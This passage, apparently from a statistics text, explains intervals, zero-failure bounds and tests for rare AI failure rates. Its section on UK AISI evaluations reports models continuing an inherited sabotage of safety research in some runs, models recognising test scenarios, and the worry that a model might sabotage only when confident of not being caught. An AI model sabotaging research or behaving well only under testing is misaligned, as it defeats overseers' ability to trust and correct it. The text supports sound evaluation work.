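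### The Wilson, mid-p and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, inverts the standard-deviation test instead. It keeps every rate p for which the observed count lies within c standard deviations of np, where c is 1.96 for a 95% interval and the standard deviation is calculated at p itself. Solving (k − np)² = c²np(1−p) for p gives the limits

(k + c²/2 ± c√(k(n−k)/n + c²/4)) / (n + c²).

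In the running example this is (6.92 ± 4.73)/203.84, or 1.07% to 5.72%.

The mid-p interval uses exact binomial probabilities but counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its lower limit is the rate at which P(X > k) + ½P(X = k) = α/2, and its upper limit is the rate at which P(X < k) + ½P(X = k) = α/2. This removes much of the exact test's excess strictness. At the 1% baseline, the one-tailed p-value for 5 failures drops from 0.052 to 0.034.

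A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the runs. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after k failures in n runs is Beta(a+k, b+n−k), and the 95% interval goes from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The usual choices are the Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, and the uniform prior, with a = b = 1.

| Method | 95% interval for 5 failures in 200 runs | Contains the 1% baseline? |
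|---|---|---|
| Normal-theory (Wald) | 0.34% to 4.66% | Yes |
| Wilson | 1.07% to 5.72% | No |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.82% to 5.74% | Yes |
| Mid-p | 0.92% to 5.45% | Yes |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.96% to 5.39% | Yes |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.10% to 5.71% | No |

The Wald interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors that Miller recommends for benchmark scores.

The Wilson interval is the only one of the four intervals without a prior that excludes the 1% baseline. It is equivalent to the standard-deviation test, which rejects 1% because z for 5 failures is 2.13, above the cutoff of 1.96. Like that test, it tends to underestimate the upper tail. The Clopper-Pearson interval includes 1% because it allows 2.5% in each tail, and the exact probability of 5 or more failures at the baseline is 5.2%.

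The uniform-prior interval excludes 1% for an unrelated reason. A uniform prior gives a failure rate between 50% and 51% the same probability as a rate below 1%, which hardly anyone would believe about a rare failure, and this pulls the interval upwards. The probability that the model's rate is below 1% is 1.6% under the uniform prior and 2.9% under the Jeffreys prior. Unlike p-values, these are probabilities of a hypothesis, but they differ by nearly a factor of two solely because of the choice of prior.

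The lower limits of 0.8% (Clopper-Pearson) and 1.1% (Wilson) look almost the same, but only with the Wilson interval could an author write that the failure rate is significantly above baseline.

### The dispute over exact intervals

Statisticians disagree about whether "exact" intervals are worth using. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, but for most rates it does so considerably more often, so it is wider than necessary. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull argued in 1998 that approximate intervals such as Wilson's are better for most purposes because their coverage is close to 95% on average. Lawrence Brown, Tony Cai and Anirban DasGupta took a similar view in 2001. They recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples and considered Clopper-Pearson wasteful unless someone strictly requires the guarantee. Simulations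 by Bowyer and colleagues support the same conclusion.

The running example illustrates these critics' point. If the true rate is 1%, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 200 runs contains it 98.4% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 94.8% of the time, almost exactly the intended 95%.

Good average coverage over many possible failure rates is little help if coverage is poor at the model's actual rate, which the evaluator doesn't know. For a true rate just under 0.09%, the Wilson interval from 200 runs has 84% coverage, because a single failure puts its lower limit above the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval has 98.6% coverage at that rate.

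I think both sides are right about the arithmetic, which leaves the question of what the interval is for.

Two-sided coverage combines two errors with very different consequences. The evaluator raises a false alarm if the lower limit is too high, but a model that fails too often looks safe if the upper limit is too low. At a true rate of 1%, all of the Wilson interval's misses are false alarms, which occur in 5.2% of evaluations instead of the intended 2.5%.

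The upper limit matters most for a release decision. An evaluator who wants only that limit should compute a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% in one tail. The last column below gives the highest probability, across true rates up to 10%, that the bound falls below the true rate.

| Method | 95% upper bound, 0 failures in 200 | 95% upper bound, 5 failures in 200 | Worst chance of a bound below the true rate |
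|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.49% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 1.33% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Mid-p | 1.14% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.95% | 4.9% | 14.7% |
| Normal-theory (Wald) | 0% | 4.3% | Close to 100% |

The first four methods nearly agree after 5 failures but differ a lot after none, when the methods with good average coverage give the lowest upper bounds. Clopper-Pearson's guarantee also takes fewer extra runs than its critics imply. To bring the upper bound down to 1% with no failures, an evaluator needs 299 runs by Clopper-Pearson, 268 by Wilson, 230 by mid-p and about 190 with the Jeffreys prior. If the decision is whether to release a model that might sabotage its users' work, a hundred extra runs are worth doing to get an error rate that holds whatever the true failure rate is.

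The exact test's strictness also makes it more likely to miss a real increase in the failure rate. With a cut-off of 6 failures, it misses 44% of models whose failure rate has tripled from 1% to 3%. An evaluator can sensibly use the exact upper bound to clear a model and a more lenient significance level to decide which models need a closer look.

### What zero failures rule out

Suppose the 200 runs contain no failures. A model with failure rate p produces that result with probability (1−p)^n. The one-sided upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to α, so (1−p)^n = α, and

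upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 200 runs at 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.49%.

When none of n runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, p, is approximately 3/n. Taking logarithms of (1−p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1−p) = −2.996, and ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this approximation, known as the rule of three, for medical readers in 1983. For 200 runs it gives 1.5%. The rule always slightly overestimates the limit, but the error is noticeable only in very small evaluations. For 10 runs it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

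Nazeri and colleagues give the zero-failure limit in its two-sided form, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 3.7. After 200 runs without a failure, the 95% limit is therefore 1.5% if one-sided and 1.8% if two-sided.

The same rule gives the number of failure-free runs needed to support a claim about the failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 such runs. The number rises to 2,995 for a rate below 0.1% and to almost 300,000 for a rate below 1 in 100,000.

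Requiring zero failures also means rejecting some good models. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. If the evaluator plans from the start for 473 runs and allows one failure, the 95% upper bound stays below 1% and the chance of rejecting this model drops to 8%. Allowing two failures with the same bound takes 628 runs.

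### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur applies these formulas to the benchmarks that laboratories use to test whether models comply with harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and zero harmful outputs in 520 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. This result is informative about common failures, but a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass the same test 59% of the time. It would pass even the largest of the eight suites in the audit, which has 2,100 prompts, 12% of the time.

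A clean result on 520 prompts barely distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, with a likelihood ratio of 0.77. At higher rates, the same result can be more informative. It is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

The evidence from a single harmful output changes with the rate too. One harmful output in 520 is 1.5 times as probable at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, and is stronger evidence than a clean result would be. But if the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, one harmful output favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to produce about five. The common advice that one observed failure outweighs any number of clean runs is therefore true only when failures are rare enough. Kaur puts the crossover for 520 prompts at a rate of 0.13%.

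These ratios depend on Kaur's choice to compare each rate with half that rate, but the choice matters little for the rare failures. Two similar rates are hard to tell apart by any method, so the choice could make clean results look weak. Even against a model that never fails, though, the ratio for the 0.1% model is 0.59, because the model that never fails always passes and the 0.1% model passes 59% of the time. No safer alternative can make the clean result stronger evidence than that.

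The required strength of evidence depends on the stakes. Kaur describes a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and initially finds the two hypotheses equally likely. For that regulator, a clean result must shift the odds by a factor of 100. If each harm rate is again compared with half that rate, this takes 915 prompts at 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

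Evaluators can get better evidence by using a procedure that better separates safe models from unsafe ones, as well as by running more prompts. In an example invented by Kaur, a red-team campaign in which experts adapt their attacks as they go succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If the campaign still succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns would multiply those odds by less than eight. A laboratory that reports only its success rate against unsafe models therefore leaves out half of the information needed to judge how strong its evidence is.

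For Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the previous answer, has run only one trial. Putting n = 100 into the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% that the evidence does not support.

### UK AISI's sabotage tests

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) reports that none of the four Anthropic models tested (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) sabotaged safety research unprompted. The institute had the models work as research agents in simulated settings inside an AI company. The 297 distinct scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method and whether the work threatened the tested model's own continued operation. An automated grader flagged some cases, but human reviewers attributed these to grader errors.

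The published summary gives the number of scenarios but not the number of runs per model, which determines the upper bound on the failure rate. If a model attempted each scenario once and the runs were independent, zero failures in 297 runs gives an upper bound of 1.0%, so the result is compatible with a model that sabotages safety research in one of every hundred such tasks. Ten independent runs of each scenario would lower the bound to 0.1%, but ten runs of the same scenario are rarely as informative as runs of ten different scenarios.

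Even that 1.0% bounds only the average sabotage rate across the scenarios. A single scenario could provoke sabotage 95% of the time and still show none in one run out of twenty.

Even the number of runs can be ambiguous, as an earlier study by the same institute shows. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage in four models, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. A second model plays the user and the computer environment. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model refuses or suspects a test, so one scenario can produce several branches. The study scores outcomes on the last branch, on any branch, or as an average over branches. With no sabotage, all three scores are zero, but the branches share a history, so counting each one as an independent run would make the upper bound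 on the sabotage rate look tighter than it is.

UK AISI also ran a test in which the model inherited a task history that already contained the start of a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The summary gives no denominators, so these rates don't establish that Opus 4.7 is the safest of the four. If it continued the sabotage in zero of 50 attempts, for example, the upper bound on its rate would be 5.8%, which is higher than the observed rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

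The bound applies only to behaviour in the tests, and more runs cannot change that. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass any number of tests. When asked, all the tested models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real deployment data. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident of not being caught. The institute asks readers to interpret its results cautiously.

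### From single attempts to long campaigns

An upper bound on the failure rate per run can look reassuring until somebody multiplies it by the number of runs in deployment. After n clean runs, the highest probability of at least one failure in the next B independent runs, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(B/n).

After 200 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of at least one failure is 1.5% for the next run, 26% for the next 20 and 95% for the next 200. A clean evaluation of 200 runs therefore gives almost no assurance that another 200 will be clean.

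Tasks with several steps are harder to analyse, because the answer also depends on how far a failed attempt sets the agent back. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that split a dangerous task into milestones and test the agent separately at each, starting from a prepared state. The unwanted event is the agent succeeding. In the paper's example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The question is how many attempts it could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

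If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises this lower bound to 185. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the answer is 10.

The gap comes from whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Suppose the agent has the same success probability p at every milestone. The probability of 40 failures in a row is (1−p)^40, which falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so the record cannot rule out success rates up to 8.8%. An agent that loses all its progress needs four successes in a row. Such a streak could end at B−3 places in B attempts, each with probability p⁴, or about 0.006%, so the total risk over 169 attempts is just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. The binomial distribution puts the probability of that at 0.8% for 10 attempts and 1.2%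 for 11.

The difference grows quickly with more attempts. At p = 8.8%, an agent that loses its progress has at most a 0.6% chance of completing the task in 100 attempts, while an agent that keeps its progress has a 98% chance, even though their evaluation records are identical.

The four-milestone record comes from a 2024 evaluation in which two early Gemini models failed every unguided attempt at a task called "Implement paper". The evaluators reported a Bayesian bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task in one trial. They claimed nothing about repeated attempts, but a reader could easily conclude from such a small number that a persistent agent with plenty of time would also be unlikely to succeed.

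All of these calculations rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success probabilities measured from prepared states are at least as high as those the agent would have in deployment, at every point and after any history. The evaluation does not test this assumption. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, reaches a milestone in a more favourable state than the evaluators prepared, or finds a route that skips a milestone. It also fails if attempts share a hidden cause. For example, an agent that happens to have the right approach might succeed at every step, so multiplying the step probabilities would badly understate the risk.

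### Failures too rare to count

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even 100,000 runs produce no failures 37% of the time. Several recent methods try to estimate such rates with far fewer runs by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for it.

Importance sampling means testing more often on inputs that are likely to cause failures. If an input has probability P in normal use and Q in the test, each failure on it counts as P/Q of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. For example, if an input makes up 1 in 10,000 normal requests and 1 in 10 test requests, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

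*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. The program first samples inputs uniformly, then repeatedly shifts its sampling towards values that produced wrong answers. This works because the errors cluster. For one model, 82% of failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model calls than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate.

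That saving was exceptional. For every other combination of model and problem it was at most a factor of about 17, and for one with a failure rate of 2.6% there was almost none. Kim and colleagues also defined a failure as a wrong majority vote over several answers, which filters out random slips and leaves the systematic errors that their method is good at finding. They expect it to do less well on single answers. That matters for safety evaluations, because one harmful action by an agent counts as a failure whatever it would have done in other attempts. Where they saw no failures in a million samples, they used the exact binomial bound instead, which is 0.00053% at 99% confidence.

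An evaluator can also change the model instead of the inputs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* considers models that developers have fine-tuned to suppress a failure. The method compares the model's probabilities for each word or word fragment before and after this training, then shifts them in the opposite direction, past their original values, until failures are common enough to count. It uses about 1,000 labelled runs of this amplified model to estimate the failure rate and how fast the logarithm of that rate changes with the amount of amplification. It then extends a straight line back to the fine-tuned model to estimate that model's failure rate.

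Extending a line that far magnifies small errors. Suppose an amplified model fails 12% of the time and is 5.5 units of amplification away from the real one. If the natural log of the failure rate falls by 1.5 per unit, the real model's failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. If the true slope is only 10% shallower, the real rate is more than twice that.

Still, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of rates measured by direct counting, some of which took tens or hundreds of thousands of runs. The same amplified runs also allow an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't need the straight line but does need the amplified model to fail in the same ways as the real one. On one target where it didn't, importance sampling could be off by a factor of more than 70, while the straight-line estimate was off by 31%. On another target, the straight-line estimate was five times too high and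 importance sampling came much closer. An evaluator can't tell in advance which estimate will be more accurate, because that requires a collection of the real model's failures, which the evaluator doesn't have.

The comparison includes only targets where direct counting found at least five failures, so it unavoidably provides little evidence about accuracy at rates too low to measure by direct counting in practice. The experiments also covered only one base model and short pieces of code. The method needs access to the word probabilities of both versions of the model, which outside evaluators often lack.

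Nazeri and colleagues avoid extrapolation but answer a narrower question. Their program searches the possible answers to one prompt, steering towards harmful ones, and adds up the probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the harmful answers it finds. Because the search may miss some harmful answers, the total is a lower bound on the model's true failure rate for that prompt. The bound depends on judging correctly which answers are harmful, but it needs no confidence level or assumption that runs are independent. It can prove that a model fails more often than some limit, even when ordinary sampling finds no failures, but it can't prove that the model fails less often than that limit.

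## One-tailed and two-tailed tests on skewed counts

For 5 failures in 200 runs, the one-tailed p-value is 0.052. Doubling it gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.103, but another rule, the default in some widely used software, gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.052. The results differ because the distribution of a rare failure count is skewed, so no low count is an obvious counterpart to 5.

### Why doubling works for symmetric counts

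*Statistical significance tests* (Cox, 1982) gives an example in which 60 of 100 people's preferences favour option D over option C. If the two are equally popular, the probability of 60 or more preferences for D is about 0.029. Sixty preferences for C would have been just as surprising, so the two-tailed p-value is twice as large, 0.057. The University of Cambridge course handbook *Statistical significance for practical experiments* justifies doubling in the same way for the sign test, which compares two systems by counting how often each one does better. Under the null hypothesis, each system wins half the time, so the number of wins follows a binomial distribution with a probability of one half, which is symmetric.

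If the expected count is 2, then 5 failures is 3 above it, but 3 below it would be −1, which is impossible. A two-tailed p-value therefore needs another rule for deciding which low counts are as extreme as 5.

### Three rules for two tails

Fay (2010) sets out three such rules in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*. Let X be the number of failures in an evaluation and k the number observed. All probabilities are calculated at the baseline rate.

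- Doubling takes the smaller of P(X ≤ k) and P(X ≥ k) and multiplies it by two, with a ceiling of 1.
- The minimum-likelihood rule adds up the probabilities of all counts, on either side, that are no more probable than k itself.
- Blaker's method takes the smaller of P(X ≤ k) and P(X ≥ k), then adds the largest tail probability on the opposite side that does not exceed it.

For 5 failures, the minimum-likelihood rule compares the probabilities of single counts. Exactly 5 failures has a probability of 0.036, while zero, the least probable count below the mean, has a probability of 0.134. The rule therefore includes no low counts, and the p-value is just the upper tail, 0.052. Blaker's method compares whole tails and gives the same p-value, because even the smallest possible lower tail (0.134) is larger than 0.052.

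The three rules don't always fall into the same pattern, as other results from 200 runs show.

| Failures in 200 runs | One tail | Doubling | Minimum likelihood | Blaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | 0.268 | 0.276 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 0.647 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.284 | 0.142 | 0.276 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.103 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

With 4 failures, the minimum-likelihood rule leaves out zero because zero failures is more probable than exactly 4 (0.134 against 0.090). Blaker's method includes zero because the probability of 4 or more failures is 0.142, slightly above the 0.134 for zero.

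Kulinskaya (2008), in *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions*, reports that for the binomial test the statistical package R used the minimum-likelihood rule, while StatXact doubled the smaller tail. The choice of rule can determine whether a result is significant, even when the expected count is fairly large. In one of her examples, testing 17 successes in 101 trials against a 10% rate gives a p-value of 0.030 by minimum likelihood and 0.06 by doubling.

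### Choosing between the rules

Kulinskaya traces the case for doubling to a 1946 letter in which Fisher argued for giving equal weight beforehand to departures in either direction. Doubling can give a figure above 1, as it does for 2 failures in 200 runs, where each tail has a probability above one half. Fay's definition therefore caps the result at 1. The result for 5 failures is also a little odd, because half of the 0.103 is meant to account for low counts, and no low count has a probability that small.

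A worse problem with the minimum-likelihood rule is that its p-value can jump when the baseline barely changes. For 5 failures in 200 runs, the p-value is 0.118 if the baseline is 1.29%. If the baseline is 1.30%, zero failures becomes slightly less probable than exactly 5, so its probability is added to the sum and the p-value rises to 0.194. No evaluation could distinguish those two baselines. Thulin and Zwanzig (2017), in *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions*, criticise several popular methods for this behaviour, which they describe as assigning different p-values to indistinguishable models. The doubled p-value rises only from 0.237 to 0.243 over the same range.

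Gibbons and Pratt (1975), in *P-values*, compared several rules for computing a two-tailed p-value. Their example had 3 successes in 10 trials and a hypothesized success rate of 60%, which gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.055. Doubling that value gave 0.110, the minimum likelihood rule gave 0.101, and a rule that takes the same number of possible counts from each end gave 0.437. They recommended reporting the one-tailed p-value and the direction of the difference, even for two-tailed tests, because the one-tailed value keeps a clear meaning.

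Kulinskaya proposes a similar rule, which divides the one-tailed p-value by the probability of a result on that side of the mean to measure how extreme the count is among counts on the same side. In the running example this gives either 0.087 or 0.111, depending on how the rule treats a count exactly equal to the mean, which she leaves open. *Two-Tailed p-Values and Coherent Measures of Evidence* (Peskun, 2020) still lists the disputed definition of two-sided p-values among the flaws of the p-value.

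Gibbons and Pratt's advice to report a one-tailed p-value with its direction works well for a failure count. Given "5 failures against an expected 2, one-tailed p = 0.052, above baseline", readers can apply whichever two-tailed rule they prefer. They can't do that with "two-tailed p = 0.052" unless the author also names the rule used.

### Tests and intervals that contradict each other

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows at most 2.5% error on each side, so it matches the doubling rule. A baseline lies inside the interval whenever the doubled p-value is above 0.05. Fay criticized R's standard functions for printing this interval next to a minimum-likelihood p-value, which can contradict it.

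His simplest example is close to the running one. If 5 events occur where a Poisson distribution predicts 1.8, the software reports a p-value of 0.036 and a 95% interval for the expected count of 1.6 to 11.7. The test therefore rejects 1.8 at the 5% level, even though the interval contains it. The doubled p-value, 0.073, is consistent with the interval. An interval built from the minimum-likelihood rule runs from 2.0 to 11.8, which excludes 1.8 and is consistent with the p-value of 0.036.

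A safety evaluation with 180 runs and a 1% baseline also has an expected count of 1.8. If 5 runs fail, the minimum-likelihood p-value is 0.036 and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.9% to 6.4%. An author could therefore report a significant difference from 1% alongside an interval that includes 1%.

Fay came across the problem while planning a drug study of a rare, serious side effect. The existing treatment had produced 2 cases in 17,877 people. If adding a second drug produced 10 cases in 20,000, the software would give a p-value of 0.042, but its 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from 0.024 to 1.050, which includes 1, the ratio when the rates are equal.

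The shorter intervals that match the other two rules come from inverting one two-sided test. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, show that this wastes less of the permitted error than inverting two one-sided tests at half the level each. But Fay notes that the shorter intervals no longer guarantee the error rate on each side separately. For 5 failures in 200 runs, the lower limit rises from 0.82% to 0.99%, exactly where a one-tailed test at the 5% level would put it. Readers who assume that a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at its lower limit would underestimate the chance of a false alarm by half. Safety evaluators usually care which side an error falls on, so doubling with the Clopper-Pearson interval is the safer choice.

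### A two-tailed test with an empty lower tail

With 200 runs and a 1% baseline, all three two-tailed rules reject the baseline at the 0.05 level when there are 6 or more failures. None can reject it for a low count, because even zero failures has a probability of 13.4% under the baseline. The test can therefore detect only an increase in the failure rate, even if an evaluator describes it as two-tailed.

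Against a 1% baseline failure rate, zero failures becomes significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test with 299 runs, the same number needed for a 95% upper confidence bound below 1%. A two-tailed test that doubles the one-tailed p-value requires 368 runs, since the probability of zero failures must then be at most 2.5%. At a 0.1% baseline, the same two-tailed test requires 3,688 runs.

Suppose retraining halves a model's failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%. The two-tailed test on 200 runs then rejects the 1% baseline in only 0.06% of evaluations, compared with 1.6% if retraining had changed nothing. Statisticians call a test biased when it is less likely to reject a false hypothesis than a true one. Kulinskaya found the same defect in a test of variance that used the minimum-likelihood rule, and concluded that it "does not deserve to be called a two-sided test". At a nominal 5% level, its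 probability of detecting a decrease fell as low as 1%.

"No significant change in either direction" is therefore a misleading summary of a 200-run evaluation at this baseline, because even a large improvement would not have been statistically significant.

### The argument for one tail

The case for testing only the upper tail has three premises.

1. The evaluation serves a decision, such as whether to release a model or hold it back for more work.
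2. Only a rise in the failure rate would change that decision. The developer would release a model that fails 1% of the time and would also release one that fails 0.2% of the time.
3. A test should spend its permitted false alarms on results that would change the decision.

If all three hold, all of α belongs in the upper tail. *One-Sided or Two-Sided ρ-Values* (1991) argues from a similar premise that the question asked in advance should determine the number of tails, and concludes that one-sided p-values suit trials meant to confirm that a drug works. *One-tailed tests* (Hales, 2024) argues that researchers should use one-tailed tests more often, provided they record the direction beforehand. These tests have the same false-positive rate as two-tailed tests and are more likely to detect an effect in the chosen direction. Hales considers them especially suitable for applied questions and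 for cases where an effect in the other direction would mean nothing.

Failure counts are whole numbers, so the advantage of a one-tailed test for rare failures comes in steps. With 200 runs it has no advantage, because one-tailed and two-tailed tests both need 6 failures to reach significance at the 0.05 level. With 198 runs, the one-tailed p-value for 5 failures is just under 0.05, so the one-tailed test needs only 5, while a two-tailed test that doubles this p-value still needs 6. If the true rate has tripled to 3%, the one-tailed test detects the increase in 71% of evaluations and the two-tailed test in 55%.

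Drug regulators have a convention that removes the gain from declaring a test one-sided. ICH E9, an international guideline on clinical trial statistics that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes, calls the choice between one-sided and two-sided tests controversial. It says that setting one-sided tests at half the usual two-sided level is preferable, so a trial that would use 5% in a two-sided test uses 2.5% in a one-sided test. This keeps the one-sided test consistent with a two-sided 95% interval.

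Safety evaluators should be careful about borrowing that convention. In a drug trial, the company usually wants a significant result because it supports the claim that the drug works, and a stricter level protects patients from a false claim. In an evaluation that looks for an increase in failures, a significant result counts against the model, so using 2.5% instead of 5% makes it easier for a worse model to pass. The same guideline says that for side effects, missing a real difference is usually a greater concern than raising a false alarm.

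### Objections to one tail

The most common objection to one-tailed tests is that an evaluator may choose the direction after seeing the count. *Statistical significance and sample size calculations*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this risk as the reason two-sided tests are standard in clinical research. Someone who always tests the tail in which the result falls is running two tests, each with its own 5% threshold. With 1,000 runs at a 1% baseline, the upper one-tailed test gives a false alarm in 4.8% of evaluations, at 16 or more failures. An evaluator who would also have announced a significant fall at 4 or fewer has a total false-alarm rate of 7.7%. With 200 runs, choosing the direction late adds no false alarms, because even zero failures would not be a significant fall.

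Writing down the test's direction before the runs begin answers this objection. The record needs to rule out switching from one tail to two as well as from two to one. The Cambridge handbook recommends two-tailed tests because they make significance harder to reach, and it forbids switching to one tail after a two-tailed test has failed. That advice suits a researcher who hopes for a significant difference, but a developer who hopes for a clean safety report is tempted to switch from one tail to two. After 5 failures in 198 runs, that switch raises the p-value from just under 0.05 to 0.10, and the increase in failures is no longer significant.

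The other objection is to the second premise. *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?* (2010) asks authors to explain why they care about only one direction and why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction exactly like a small difference in the expected one. A safety evaluator often can't give the second explanation.

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 runs, where the baseline rate of 1% predicts 10 failures. At that rate, a count this low would occur in about one in 2,000 evaluations. The model may have improved, but a broken tool could also have stopped the agent before it had a chance to do harm, or the automated grader might have missed failures. Or the model may have recognised the test, as the models in UK AISI's sabotage tests could when asked, and behaved better than it would in use. A careful evaluator would investigate all of these possibilities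 before approving a release, so a fall in failures does change what the evaluator does next.

Supporters of one-tailed tests can reply that a suspiciously low failure count is a separate problem with its own remedy. The p-value cannot distinguish an improved model from a broken test, but an evaluator can find broken tools by reading the records of a few runs, whatever the count. This reply is strongest for small evaluations, because a two-tailed test on 200 runs cannot flag a suspiciously low count.

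In larger evaluations, the evaluator can divide α unevenly between the tails. With 1,000 runs, a 1% baseline and an α of 5%, a test with 4% in the upper tail and 1% in the lower triggers an alarm at 17 or more failures, or at 2 or fewer. An equal split triggers one at 18 or more, or at 3 or fewer. The uneven test detects increases slightly more often and still flags results low enough to warrant checking the evaluation setup. This seems the best compromise when there are enough runs for a low count to be significant. With fewer runs, even zero failures would not be significant, so a one-tailed test plus a direct check of the evaluation is more honest than a nominally two-tailed test.

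### The burden of proof

An upper-tailed test for a failure rate above 1% assumes that the model's rate is no higher than 1% unless the data show otherwise. Moving from two tails to one makes that assumption easier to reject, but the burden of proof is still on whoever suspects a higher rate, so choosing the upper tail does not make the test cautious.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is acceptable. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. For a failure rate, the evaluator first sets the highest acceptable rate, such as 3% where the baseline is 1%. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is 3% or more, and the evaluator rejects it only if the failure count is low enough. The p-value is the probability of k or fewer failures at a rate of exactly 3%. This test is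 also one-tailed, but it uses the lower tail.

The two tests can give opposite verdicts on the same data, in either direction.

| Result | Is the rate above 1%? | Is the rate below 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 200 runs | p = 0.052, no significant rise | p = 0.44, not shown |
| 40 failures in 2,000 runs | p below 0.0001, significant rise | p below 0.01, shown |

With 5 failures in 200 runs, an evaluator using the first test would clear the model, but one using the second would not. The second p-value is large because a model with a 3% failure rate produces 5 or fewer failures in 44% of such evaluations. With 40 failures in 2,000 runs, the verdicts are reversed. The observed rate of 2% is clearly above the baseline and clearly below the limit, so the model fails more often than the baseline but at an acceptable rate.

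ICH E9 calls it inappropriate to conclude that two treatments are equivalent, or that one is not inferior, because a test found no significant difference between them. In 20 runs, a test for a rise above a 1% baseline needs at least 2 failures to reach significance, so a model with a true failure rate of 5% shows no significant rise in 74% of evaluations. In 200 runs, that falls to 6%. A developer who wants to report "no significant rise" therefore benefits from doing fewer runs. In the non-inferiority test with a 3% limit, the same model can pass at most 5% of the time, however few runs the developer does.

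Good models often do not pass this test when the number of runs is small. With 200 runs and a 3% limit, a model passes only if it fails at most once, and a model at the 1% baseline passes in 40% of evaluations. With 400 runs, it may fail up to 6 times and passes in 89%. A limit equal to the baseline would be nearly useless, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of showing that its rate is below 1%.

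The verdict also depends on the margin. The 95% upper bound for 5 failures in 200 runs is 5.2%, so this result fails a 3% limit but passes a 6% limit. The guideline requires the trial plan to state the margin, which is the largest difference that doctors could accept, and to justify it on medical grounds. An evaluator would similarly have to explain why a 3% rate of a particular failure is tolerable. That might be possible for deleted files, but probably not for sabotage.

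ICH E9 warns that many flaws in the design or conduct of a non-inferiority trial tend to push its result towards finding no difference. This matters particularly for AI evaluations, where a fault in the test environment can keep an agent from reaching any files. The agent then cannot delete them, and zero failures in 99 runs is enough to pass a test with a 3% failure limit.

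## Comparing the failure counts of two models

The tests so far compare one failure count with a fixed rate. To find out whether a new model fails more often than the old one, a developer has to compare two counts, and chance affects both. Suppose model A fails in none of 100 runs and model B fails in five of 100. The standard tests give two-tailed p-values from 0.024 to 0.059, so whether the difference is significant at the 5% level depends on the test.

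| Test | What it treats as fixed | Two-tailed p-value, 0 of 100 against 5 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled z-test | Runs per model | 0.024 |
| Barnard's test | Runs per model | about 0.03 |
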